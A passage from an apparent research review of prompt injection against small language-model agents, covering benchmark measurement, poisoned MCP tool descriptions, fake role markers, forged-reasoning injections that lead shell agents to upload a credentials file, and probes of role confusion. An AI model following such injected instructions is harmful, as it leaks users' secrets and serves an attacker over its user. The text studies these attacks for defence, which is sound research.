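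The shell benchmark counted compromised runs in two ways, once with a judge model and once with a program that looked for evidence. Comparing the two counts gives a rough idea of how often agents finish an attack they have adopted. The program's count was 54% of the judge's for Llama-3.2-3B, 63% to 66% for the other three small models, 80% for GPT-4o-mini and 98% for GPT-5. The gap narrows as the agents become more competent, as one would expect if weak agents often adopt an attack and then fail to finish it.

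These ratios only approximate P(complete given adopt), because the program also found evidence in runs that the judge had cleared. For GPT-5.4, Nguyen and colleagues report a rate of 19.6% from the program and 12.6% from the judge.

#### Carrying out several steps

Errors compound over a sequence of actions. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.9 completes a five-step attack 59% of the time. At 0.6 per step, it completes only 8%. These figures are again invented and assume that the steps are independent, but they illustrate how a modest gain in reliability can greatly increase the success rate of a long attack. The same gain also helps the agent complete the user's tasks.

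If a model can't complete a long attack, an attacker can choose a shorter one. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) points out that an agent may seem to resist an injection in WASP only because following it takes too much work. The paper adds an attack in which the agent only has to click a highlighted link to an outside website. A model's failure at a long attack is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a short one.

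An attack can do harm even if the agent doesn't complete it. If the contractor's instruction were to upload the project files and then delete them, an agent might get the upload wrong and still delete the files.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, hid instructions in the descriptions of tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. These descriptions are always in the prompt, so the agent almost always reaches the hidden instructions, and differences in ASR come almost entirely from adoption and completion.

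The benchmark has 32 attacks in six risk categories. In some, the attacker offers a new tool, such as a weather forecaster whose description claims that the agent must list the files on the desktop to get current data. In others, the attacker changes the description of a tool the agent already uses. Liu and colleagues ran each attack five times on each of eight models in an isolated container. Scripts collected changed files and server logs, and a person checked them to decide whether the attack had its intended effect.

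The attack success rate averaged 99.7% for GPT-4o, 98.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.3% for Qwen3-32B, the lowest of the eight models.

| Risk category | GPT-4o | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command execution | 98% | 64% | 15% |
| Code injection | 100% | 70% | 96% |
| Leak of sensitive information | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Abuse of email and network access | 100% | 98% | 81% |
| Abuse of file operations | 100% | 62% | 96% |
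| Bypass of permissions | 100% | 100% | 48% |

Liu and colleagues call this pattern a "paradox of capability". In their view, a model trained to follow complex instructions works through every detail of a tool's description, including the malicious ones. They suggest that Qwen3-32B sometimes "failed safely" because it couldn't carry out the several steps an attack required.

The study didn't measure whether that explanation is right, though it fits the invented example. The published rates don't separate runs in which Qwen3-32B tried and failed from runs in which it ignored the instruction. The model was generally capable, since it completed 99% of the users' requests in the command-execution category and carried out 96% of the code-injection attacks. It may have failed at a particular kind of command, or been more likely to ignore commands than other requests.

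The rates are also rough. For Qwen3-32B, they are 56.3% for new tools and 68.8% for altered tools, both below the 72.3% average over the six categories. Qwen3-32B is also one of the larger reference models, so the study provides no direct evidence about small ones.

The clearest result on adoption is that attacks succeeded more often through a familiar poisoned tool than through a new one. The average success rates over the eight models were 95.2% and 82.8%. Every model showed this difference, though GPT-4o's rate was close to 100% in both cases. Liu and colleagues think that agents trust familiar tools more.

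Some DeepSeek and Claude agents carried out the attack, noticed from the result that something had gone wrong, and undid the change without being asked. Undoing the change can limit the damage from a destructive attack, but it doesn't help once data has been stolen.

### Reasoning before acting

Many open-weight models, including Qwen3, can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user can switch this "thinking" on or off. Reasoning might help an agent notice that the user never asked for an upload, which would lower adoption. It might also help the agent work out how to do the upload correctly, which would raise completion. Reasoning can therefore raise or lower ASR overall.

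In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied how long open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters reasoned. They shortened the reasoning by cutting the model off at a set number of tokens and making it answer, and lengthened it by inserting "Wait" whenever the model stopped too early.

Wu and colleagues tested prompt injection with a dataset in which a block of data contains an instruction unrelated to the main one. The share of these extra instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% with 100 tokens of reasoning to about 75% with 16,000. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to their prompts, which told the model not to follow other instructions in the data block. With more room to reason, the model recognised and applied that rule more often.

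This dataset mostly tests adoption. The models only had to write text, so longer reasoning could do little to help the attack. It could help more when the model is an agent with tools, especially if the harness executes tool calls that the model makes while reasoning.

Wu and colleagues simulated that case with a prompt telling the model it could call programs while reasoning. The share of attacks that Phi-4-reasoning withstood fell from 100% with 100 reasoning tokens to about 87% with 8,000. A model that considers a harmful call and then rejects it does no damage if the harness waits for the final decision, but the rejection comes too late if the harness has already executed the call.

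Their mathematical argument assumes that each token has at least a small probability *p* of being or beginning something harmful, whatever came before. The probability of at least one such token in *L* tokens is then at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. With an invented risk of one in 10,000 per token, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 55% for 8,000. Real models need not have a constant minimum risk, and Phi-4-reasoning's failures rose much less steeply. The models tested also had no built-in support for tool calls, so the test shows that the danger exists but doesn't measure it for a normal agent.

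Thinking can increase ASR even in an ordinary agent. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen-Flash with thinking off and on in four scenarios. For an attack written in ordinary language, the results were:

| Scenario | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Travel | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Slack | 46.7% | 71.4% |
| Banking | 33.3% | 66.0% |

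The paper's explanation is that thinking made the model better at carrying out complex injected goals but no better at detecting them. In terms of the three steps, completion rose and adoption did not fall enough to offset the increase. But the paper infers this from the final ASR, and the result covers only one model.

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) measures how much of the variation in a Qwen3 agent's outcomes is already fixed when the agent reads the injection. With the same sampling settings, that share was 0.24 lower with thinking on (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.46). Noticing an injection is a poor predictor of what the agent will do about it, since the agent discussed the injection early in its reasoning in most runs where it complied, but also in nearly half of those where it resisted.

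Thinking doesn't reliably improve instruction following in small models either. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on prompts with checkable requirements. Thinking lowered their accuracy by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but it changed the result on many more prompts than that drop suggests. For Qwen3-1.7B, it turned 8.3% of the prompts from failures into successes and 11.8% from successes into failures. Three of four Tencent Hunyuan models did slightly better with thinking on.

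Longer reasoning is most likely to help a model resist injection when the prompt states that text in files and tool results carries no authority, and the harness executes nothing until the reasoning ends. The extra planning is also less useful to an attacker if the model already completes most attacks without thinking. Xu and colleagues measured all their AgentDojo rates with thinking switched off, so the same models will probably have different rates, higher or lower, with it on.

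### When measurements merge the steps

Researchers disagree about how far an agent must get before an attack counts as successful. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that WASP separates partial progress from completion of the attacker's goal. Yet *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts a WASP attack as successful once the injection has diverted the agent from the user's task, even if the agent never achieves the attacker's goal. *ASPI* also counts partial compliance as success. Rashidi counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's address, file or other target appears in a tool call.

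A model that tries to follow many injected instructions but completes few of them looks vulnerable under broader definitions of attack success and safe under narrower ones. Both kinds of definition are reasonable, but readers comparing rates across papers need to know which one each paper used.

Limits on a run can also hide whether a model would complete a step of the attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest judged ASR in the shell benchmark, 3.2%, but its runs often stopped early because they hit a spending limit. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this figure as a sign of robustness, and their program detected evidence of compromise in 11.4% of the same model's runs.

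#### Four defects in one benchmark

Shaw audited an existing prompt-injection benchmark and found four defects, each of which produced believable but wrong numbers.

The harness never delivered 39 of the 43 attack texts, but it counted all 43 scenarios as attacks. It planted the attacker's text only if a field describing the data source matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it planted nothing and gave no warning, and the agent saw the shared environment's default content.

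The harness recorded a success whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, regardless of the arguments. If the user asked for one database query and the attacker wanted a different one that extracts bank details, an agent that ran only the user's query would still count as compromised.

Shaw scored 258 recorded runs by tool name alone and again with a check of the arguments. The ASR was 21.7% with the first method and 1.2% with the second. The difference comes from 53 runs in which the agent used the tool the scoring looked for, but for a legitimate purpose. The runs cover Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, both with and without defences, and all three real successes came from GPT-5.6 Terra.

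The benchmark's shared emails and files lacked items that many user tasks needed. When an agent failed because a file didn't exist or because the model couldn't produce tool calls, the harness counted the failure as a legitimate action wrongly blocked by the defence. An earlier report had concluded that Gemma 4 12B couldn't use tools, but the model passed all ten of Shaw's trivial tasks.

On the same runs, the corrected measure lowered this false-rejection rate from 10.3% to 6.7%. It still overcounts. With no defence in place, it gives 7.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 8.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, although nothing could have wrongly blocked either agent.

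The harness saved only overall percentages, not the individual tool calls and their arguments, so nobody could find the other three defects from the published results or correct the scores later.

Shaw's replacement harness gives every scenario its own files, emails and database. It does not run if the planted text has no valid location or is somewhere the user's task would never lead the agent. It counts an attack as successful only if the agent makes a tool call with the attacker's arguments, and it saves every call.

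#### Llama-3.1-8B, measured again

The reported attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62.8% in the audited harness to zero in 43 runs in the corrected one. The agent reached the planted text in 41 of those runs and completed the user's part of the task in 72% of runs. It also completed 11 of 12 ordinary tasks, so neither a failure to read the text nor a general inability to act explains the result.

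These were new runs with different scenarios. Shaw attributes the old figure largely to undelivered text and scoring by tool name, but nobody can say how much each contributed, because an agent's response to text it never received can't be scored.

Zero successes in 43 runs is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8% on attacks of this kind. Shaw didn't adapt the attacks to the model, and most were subtle instructions that required several steps, so a cruder or better-optimised attack might work. The harness has only five tools, for reading and sending email, reading and writing files, and querying a database. The audit has one author and covers one benchmark, so it doesn't show how common the four defects are in others.

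Other measurements of the same model suggest that zero understates the attack success rate. On AgentDojo, Xu and colleagues counted 33 successful attacks in 929 runs (3.6%), which is consistent with Shaw's result. In the shell benchmark, the program's rate was 13.9%. The attacks and harnesses differ too much to show why the rates vary, but all three are far below 62.8%.

#### A model that cannot act

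Qwen2.5-Coder-7B failed all ten trivial tasks, so it would have scored close to zero on any attack that requires a tool call. Shaw therefore reports its security as unmeasurable. A low attack success rate would have shown only that the model couldn't complete the attack, not whether it adopts injected instructions. In a harness that accepts commands as plain text, the same model might be able to act for both its user and an attacker.

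## Why models mistake data for instructions

In the project folder example, the harness's role labels mark the request for a summary as the user's and the contractor's notes as tool output. If the agent still uploads the credentials, the model may have failed to track where the instruction came from, or it may have tracked the source correctly and followed the instruction anyway. Researchers have begun to distinguish these cases by examining a model's internal activity while it processes an attack.

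### Roles in a single stream of text

Before every turn, software converts the whole conversation into a single sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. It follows the model's formatting rules, called a *chat template*. A typical template marks the start and end of each message and names the role just after the opening marker (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*). The contractor's notes therefore reach the model as an opening marker, the word "tool", the text of the notes and a closing marker.

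The markers are special tokens that only the template can insert. If an attacker types the characters of a marker into a file, the software splits them into several ordinary tokens, so the fake marker differs from a real one in the model's input. A model could find the role of any text by going back to the last real marker and reading the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues designed a two-layer network that does this and proved that it always finds the right role, up to a chosen conversation length. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain why models fail at this task.

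The more likely explanation is that training doesn't require a model to learn this rule. In ordinary conversations, user messages come after a user tag and also read like user messages, while tool results tend to look like data. A model can therefore identify roles correctly in training by relying on any of several cues, which give different answers only under attack. Edelman and colleagues worked out what would happen with three such rules:

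| How the model identifies the role | Normal conversation | Tool output worded like a user's request | Tool output with fake markers | Both tricks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and style | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Last marker, real or fake | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Last real marker | Right | Right | Right | Right |

They also trained a tiny network on artificial conversations made of random symbols, in stages that imitate the training of a real model. Once it had learned the conversation format, it identified roles almost perfectly in clean conversations, but user-like text in a tool message caused errors. The experiment shows how such a shortcut can arise, but because the training data was artificial, it doesn't establish how the shortcut arose in Qwen or Llama.

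### Perceiving a role or recognising an attack

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes two ways a model can resist an injected instruction. With *role perception*, the model recognises that the contractor's notes are tool output and doesn't follow commands in them. With *attack memorisation*, it refuses a request to upload credentials because it recognises the request as similar to attacks it saw in training.

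Only role perception generalises to new attacks, because the injected instruction still arrives in a tool result however the attacker words it. Memorisation depends on the instruction's content and wording, which the attacker can keep changing until the model no longer detects the attack. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human attackers and adaptive attacks reached success rates close to 100% against models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks.

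Memorisation can also make an agent less useful. A model that has learned to treat every upload of a credentials file as suspicious may refuse a user who wants to back one up, because its response depends on the action and not on who requested it.

These two explanations don't cover every case. A model might ignore the upload because it has nothing to do with writing a summary. It might also perceive the role correctly and still comply, like the agents that *ASPI* calls "persuaded", so role perception doesn't protect an agent unless the model acts on it.

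### Role probes

As a model processes a token, each layer updates a list of numbers called the token's *hidden state*. A *linear probe* is a classifier that converts a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability, for example that the token belongs to a user message.

Tags and writing style nearly always match in real conversations, so training such a probe on those conversations would not show which one the model relies on. Ye and colleagues instead put each of 250 passages of ordinary web text under five role tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Since the same words appeared under every tag, the probe could learn only how the tag itself changed the hidden states.

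The probe gives every token a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the user role *Userness*, for the tool role *Toolness*, and for the reasoning role *CoTness*, after the chain of thought that some models write before they answer.

#### Reasoning under a user tag

They first applied the probe to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. The test text was a short conversation about growing tomatoes, including the reasoning the model had written. The reasoning had an average CoTness of 85% with the correct tags and still had 83% without any tags.

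Ye and colleagues then put the entire conversation under a single user tag. The reasoning still had a CoTness of 85% and a Userness of only 2%, so its style had a stronger effect than the tag. Because the probe had learned from tags alone, the style must have produced much the same pattern in the hidden states as a reasoning tag does.

#### User messages under a tool tag

The 85% figure comes from one conversation, but a broader test gave similar results. Ye and colleagues compared human-written messages from 200 conversations under the correct user tag with the same messages under a tool tag. The tool-tag version resembles an injection because text that sounds like a user appears in a place reserved for data.

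| Model | Userness under user tag | Userness under tool tag | Toolness under tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If the models relied on tags, Userness would have fallen to nearly zero. The tag therefore affects Userness much less than the style of the text does.

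All four models are larger than the small models people run on laptops, so the table is indirect evidence about an 8-billion-parameter agent. The test also put whole conversations under the tool tag, whereas an injected instruction is usually a few lines in a longer document. In attacks on agents, Ye and colleagues measured an average Userness of 51% and a Toolness of 32% for the injected command, which is a much less one-sided result.

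#### Other cues

The position of text, like its style, can mislead a model about roles. In gpt-oss-20b, the only model Ye and colleagues tested for this, the probe classified text near the beginning of the context as a system prompt even without a system tag. When they inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens into a conversation, the probe gave it only about a 5% probability of having the system role.

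Edelman and colleagues compared style with fake markers by asking models directly whether a message containing a certain phrase was a tool result. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake markers did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. Either trick alone completely fooled Qwen3.5-27B, and training it to resist one gave it little or no protection against the other. Ye and colleagues' emphasis on style therefore fits some models better than others.

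An attacker can combine the two cues, as Edelman and colleagues did on AgentDojo's workspace tasks. They compared how often a model carried out the same task when the attacker injected it and when the user requested it. GPT-5.4 completed the task in 47.8% of runs for the attacker and 49.8% for the user, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed it in 22.0% and 34.8%. The comparison separates a model's tendency to refuse a task from its ability to distinguish between the user and the attacker, and on this measure GPT-5.4 made almost no distinction.

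The attacker in this test could insert any characters into a tool result. AgentDojo's standard harness alters some of those characters. With that harness, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5. After the format of the tool results changed, it worked on both models.

#### How far to trust the probes

Edelman and colleagues call Ye and colleagues' probes an inconsistent tool because they were trained on single messages rather than conversations. But Edelman and colleagues' own results support role confusion without relying on a probe. When asked who had sent each part of a tool message, the models named the wrong sender only for injected parts that they had also acted on.

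### A shell agent with a credentials file

Ye and colleagues also tested role confusion on agents whose only tool was a shell. The agent's folder contained a `.env` file, where programs often keep passwords and access keys. The user asked the agent to fetch a web page and summarise it.

The researchers hid an injection in copies of 100 Wikipedia pages and tested two versions of each page. The first version contained an ordinary injection, a command worded like a user's request to find and upload the credentials file. The second added a paragraph that imitated the model's own reasoning style and concluded that the upload was allowed.

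| Injection | gpt-oss-20b | Other models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary command | 26% | 0–2% |
| Command with forged reasoning | 56–70% | 56–70% |

The table gives the range across all models for the forged reasoning. A second language model judged the runs and counted any attempt to upload the file as a success, even if the upload failed. The figures therefore measure how often the agent acted on the instruction, and the share of runs in which the file was uploaded may be lower.

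The large increase after the extra paragraph was added to the web page fits better with the models having memorised a familiar kind of attack than with their keeping track of where text came from. The results for ordinary commands suggest that most of the models treated the page as having no authority, but if they had, the extra paragraph should have made little difference, since it was tool output too.

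The added paragraph also gave a reason for the upload, so it might have worked by persuading the models. Ye and colleagues examined this possibility in a chat test with harmful requests, where style evidently mattered much more than argument. Forged reasoning succeeded about as often with an absurd justification (60%) as with a plausible one (63%). When they rewrote the same arguments in ordinary prose, success fell from 61% to 10%, and the text's average CoTness in gpt-oss-20b fell from 79% to 29%. The chat test involved no tools, so it only indirectly explains the behaviour of the shell agents.

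### Does role confusion predict success?

If role confusion causes agents to follow injected commands, attacks should succeed more often when the command has higher Userness. Ye and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b and the same shell task by placing the same command in 212 different frames. Some frames stated that the text came from the user, some imitated the message formats of other models, and some gave no hint about the source. The probe measured only the command, excluding the frame.

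Over 1,000 runs, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Plain statements about the source clearly affected the probe. Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of all frames but 100% of the top 5% by Userness.

Higher Userness might be only a side effect of whatever makes these frames work. To test this, Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that controlled for the role each frame claimed. Userness still predicted success (coefficient 6.01, standard error 1.30), with a rise of 10 percentage points multiplying the odds of success by an estimated 1.8. Some other feature of the frames could still raise both Userness and success, and the test covers only one command, ten web pages and one model.

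*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) tests an adapted role probe on two other models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and reports its performance as an *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless texts score 0.7 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

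The adapted probe distinguished successful attacks from harmless texts with an AUROC of 0.822 on Qwen and 0.802 on Gemma, compared with 0.631 and 0.757 for unsuccessful attacks. Role confusion was again stronger when the attack worked. However, this probe measured how much the injected text resembled a system message, not a user message, and Gupta and Tembey judged success from the model's written responses. Their result therefore supports the general idea more than the exact relationship that Ye and colleagues found.

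### Tracing a tool choice through the layers

A probe can show that a model's hidden states contain some information, but not that the model uses it. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) investigates both the presence and the use of information in models small enough to run on a laptop, mainly Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B.

#### Reading the role

Yu and colleagues wrote prompts in which the same command was either an instruction to carry out or part of a text to process. In one prompt, they asked the model to execute a request to add two numbers, and in another, to summarise a note containing that request. Each command appeared with and without quotation marks and in several wordings, giving 1,440 prompts per model. A probe used the hidden state of the last token before the model's response to classify the command as an instruction or as data.

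In the strictest test, the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role after training the probe. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.924 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B. It would have failed if it had merely learned that commands in quotation marks were data. A classifier given only surface features, such as length, position and punctuation, scored 0.508, which is close to guessing.

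#### Changing the role

To find where a model's choice of action can be changed, Yu and colleagues used *activation patching*, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. Their main test used 100 pairs of prompts.

1. They ran the model on a request that called for a weather tool and saved the hidden state of the last token at a chosen layer.
2. They ran it on a request that called for a calculator and replaced the hidden state at the same layer and position with the saved one.
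3. They let the remaining layers run normally and checked whether the model now chose the weather tool.

If the choice changes, the copied state contains information that can determine the choice from that layer onwards. A complete copy doesn't show which part of the state matters, so Yu and colleagues also copied only the part related to role. They averaged the hidden states for instructions and for data in the earlier prompts and took the direction from the data average to the instruction average. With **d** as a vector of length one in this direction, **h** as the original state and **h**ᴰ as the saved state, the new state is:

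**h**′ = **h** + [**d** · (**h**ᴰ − **h**)] **d**

This formula changes only the part of the state along **d**. A third version copied everything except that part. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, each version changed the tool choice in the following share of pairs.

| Layer | Whole state | Role direction only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
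| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

The probe could already detect the role in layers where patching along the role direction did not affect the model's choice. Yu and colleagues call this a gap between readability and actionability. Even if a defender finds a layer where the role is easy to read, a change there may not alter what the agent does.

They tested the role direction on its own only in Qwen-2.5-7B. In the other two models they copied the whole state, which also had little effect until the later layers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the choice changed in 75% of pairs at layer 18 and in all of them at layer 22. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching at layer 12 barely changed the two tools' scores, but patching at layer 16 changed them enough to reverse the average preference.

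The patching result doesn't prove that the model normally uses role to choose its tools. Both prompts in each pair were direct requests from the user, so they differed in the tool they needed but not in the role of the text. A direction that represented only role should have been almost the same in both prompts, leaving little to copy. Yet the direction controlled most of the choice between the weather tool and the calculator, probably because in the later layers it also contains information about the action the model is about to take.

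#### Applying the edits to attacks

Tests on AgentDojo strengthen that doubt. Yu and colleagues used the role direction, without refitting it, to separate 96 runs in which an attack had succeeded from 96 in which the agent had resisted. The result was close to chance at layers 4 and 8, but the AUROC reached 0.835 at layer 24, so the direction was related to the outcome of real attacks.

In 240 attacked runs of Qwen-2.5-7B in the Slack environment, editing the hidden states along the role direction lowered the attack success rate only from 34.6% to 33.8%, about as much as editing along a random direction did. Editing along a direction calculated from earlier successful and failed Slack attacks lowered it to 21.2%. The role edit had worked better on simpler artificial attacks, where it reduced the success rate from 46% to 26%.

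Directions learned in one environment also transferred poorly to another. In one test, an edit using a direction learned in Slack lowered the attack success rate in Workspace only from 31.2% to 30.5%. If a single internal signal for role decided whether attacks succeed, the same edit should have worked in both environments.

The effect also depended on which tokens were edited. In another set of 96 attacked runs, editing the hidden states of the injected text lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's ASR from 84.4% to 28.1%. Editing the last token before the next action lowered it to 31.3%, while editing a random token left it at 83.3%. At layer 24, a single edit was much less effective in runs with three or more steps. Editing the whole tool output at that layer largely restored the effect, which suggests that the model was drawing on the injected text again from other positions.

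### Whether the two findings conflict

Ye and colleagues found that style overrides role tags, while Yu and colleagues found that a probe can identify role regardless of format. The two groups mean different things by "role" and "format", which is why their findings seem to contradict each other.

| | Ye and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What "role" means | The tag around the text | Whether the user wants the model to execute the text or process it as data |
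| Training examples for the probe | The same web text under different tags | The same commands with different requests from the user, all under a user tag |
| Tokens the probe reads | Every token in the text | The last token before the response |
| Misleading cue in the test | Writing style | Quotation marks |

Yu and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B, which shows that the model's hidden state reflects what the user wants done with a piece of text. It doesn't show that the model respects tool tags, because they never put the tag in conflict with the writing style. The probe may even have learned the difference between a request to execute and a request to summarise, which would be useful to the model but gives little information about where the text came from.

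The results of Ye and colleagues also do not show that a model forgets its task. In the project folder example, the hidden states of the contractor's instruction could resemble those of a user's message while the hidden state of the last token before the next action still reflects the user's request for a summary. The model would then have two apparent requests from the user, and it might carry out both.

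The findings are therefore compatible, but Ye and colleagues go too far in saying that role boundaries do not exist inside the model, because their own measurements show that a tool tag lowers Userness somewhat. The best test for small models would vary the tag and the style of the same command independently and record both the probe's reading and the agent's tool calls. Edelman and colleagues cite related work on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in which probes predicted when the models would follow the instruction hierarchy, the rule that some roles' instructions outrank others.

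### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

Role confusion can't account for every successful attack. Gupta and Tembey compared the role probe with PIShield, a detector trained to distinguish prompts with injections from those without. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, PIShield's AUROC was 0.898 for unsuccessful attacks but only 0.637 for successful ones. One likely reason is that obvious injections are easier to detect and reject, while subtle ones give the detector a weaker signal and influence the response more.

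A model can also recognise the danger and still act on the injection. Gupta and Tembey describe a study by Dong and colleagues (2026) of 634 turns in which an agent running Qwen3-8B, a small model, had met an injection and a probe had detected the exposure in the model's hidden states. In 47.0% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, it didn't discuss the risk.

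These figures are not attack success rates, because a model that takes no defensive action may still not complete the attack. They show that a small model may need more than a clear signal about where a text came from. Better role perception would help an agent that mistakes the contractor's instruction for the user's, but not one that recognises the risk and uploads the file anyway.

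## How susceptibility changes with model size

Xu and colleagues tested 15 undefended models against AgentDojo's standard attack. In two widely used open-weight families, Qwen3 and Gemma 4, the number of successful attacks rose with each increase in model size.

| Model | Successful attacks (of 929) | ASR | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63 | 6.8% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 115 | 12.4% | 33.0% |
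| Qwen3-8B | 181 | 19.5% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 278 | 29.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 6 | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 75 | 8.1% | 49.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 357 | 38.4% | 81.4% |

Gemma 4 12B had the highest attack success rate of all 15 models, above the two reference models with 32 and 35 billion parameters. Within both the four Qwen3 models and the three Gemma models, the rate rose with size. If size made no difference, both groups would fall in that order about once in 144 times.

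Inverse scaling occurs when a larger model does worse than a smaller one. The idea that prompt injection is an example goes back to *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), a collection of tasks with this property. In one task, the model had to process text without following any instructions in it, and the text contained a new instruction. Medium-sized models generally kept to the original task, apparently because they didn't recognize the new instruction, while larger models followed it more often. Those models only wrote text. An AgentDojo attack also requires tool calls, which larger models are usually better at making.

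### Exceptions to the trend

Xu and colleagues tested one other family in two sizes. Attacks succeeded in 20.6% of runs against Qwen3.5-4B and 12.3% against Qwen3.5-9B. Among the remaining models, the attack success rate doesn't follow size closely either.

| Model | Successful attacks (of 929) | ASR | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 115 | 12.4% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 156 | 16.8% | 61.9% |
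| Qwen3.5-4B | 191 | 20.6% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 131 | 14.1% | 52.6% |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 296 | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 114 | 12.3% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 211 | 22.7% | 90.7% |

Among the 8-billion-parameter models, Granite 4.2's attack success rate is nine times that of Llama 3.1. Across the whole Qwen3 range, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the rate varies only four- to fivefold. Knowing only that a model has 8 billion parameters is therefore little help in predicting how often this attack will succeed.

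Models of the same size can differ in susceptibility. Among three Qwen models with 4 billion parameters, ASR rose from 12.4% for Qwen3-4B to 16.8% for its updated 2507 release and 20.6% for Qwen3.5-4B. Benign utility rose much faster across the same releases, from 33.0% to 90.7%.

Across all 15 models, the published counts give a rank correlation of about 0.6 between size and ASR, where 1 would mean the two orders match exactly. The correlation between benign utility and ASR is also about 0.6. Eight of the 15 models come from Qwen, so the set provides less independent evidence than 15 unrelated models would.

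The shell benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues provides no evidence that susceptibility rises with size among small models. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of its four small models, had the highest rate of compromised runs, and Gemma-3-12B had a lower rate than Llama-3.1-8B. Even the two Llama models come from different releases, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Resistance or inability

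A model that completes few of the user's tasks will probably complete few of the attacker's. Benign utility therefore gives a rough idea of whether a model with a low attack success rate (ASR) is resisting injections or is unable to carry them out.

If a model's ability to complete attacks grows in proportion to its benign utility, dividing the growth in attack success rate (ASR) by the growth in utility estimates how much more often the larger model tries to follow the injected instruction.

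| Change in size | ASR multiplied by | Benign utility multiplied by | ASR growth divided by utility growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B to 32B | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4, E4B to 12B | 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B to 9B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

For Qwen3, greater competence explains nearly all of the rise in ASR. The smallest Qwen3 model looks safer mainly because it is a poor agent. Gemma 4's ASR, however, grew almost three times as fast as its utility. Starting from E2B instead of E4B would make that figure 28, but E2B's six successes are too few for a reliable ratio. For Qwen3.5, utility hardly changed and ASR fell by 40%, so the larger model probably acted on the injected instruction less often.

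The assumption behind this calculation is crude. An attacker's goal may need fewer steps or different tools than a typical user task, in which case ability at one poorly predicts ability at the other. Utility under attack provides a second clue. An agent that starts on the attacker's goal and fails will often leave the user's task unfinished too, so many failed attempts should lower utility.

In the Qwen3 family, the attack lowered the share of completed user tasks by about a fifth to a quarter at every size. This fits with the models trying to follow the injected instruction at similar rates but differing in how well they carry it out. Gemma 4 E2B completed about the same share with the attack (38.5%) as without it (38.1%), while the share fell by 17% for E4B and 22% for the 12B model, relative to their clean runs. E2B therefore seems to have mostly ignored the injected message rather than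 tried and failed to follow it. The attacked and clean runs weight the user tasks differently, so a difference of a few points means little, but the contrast between E2B and the 12B model is much larger.

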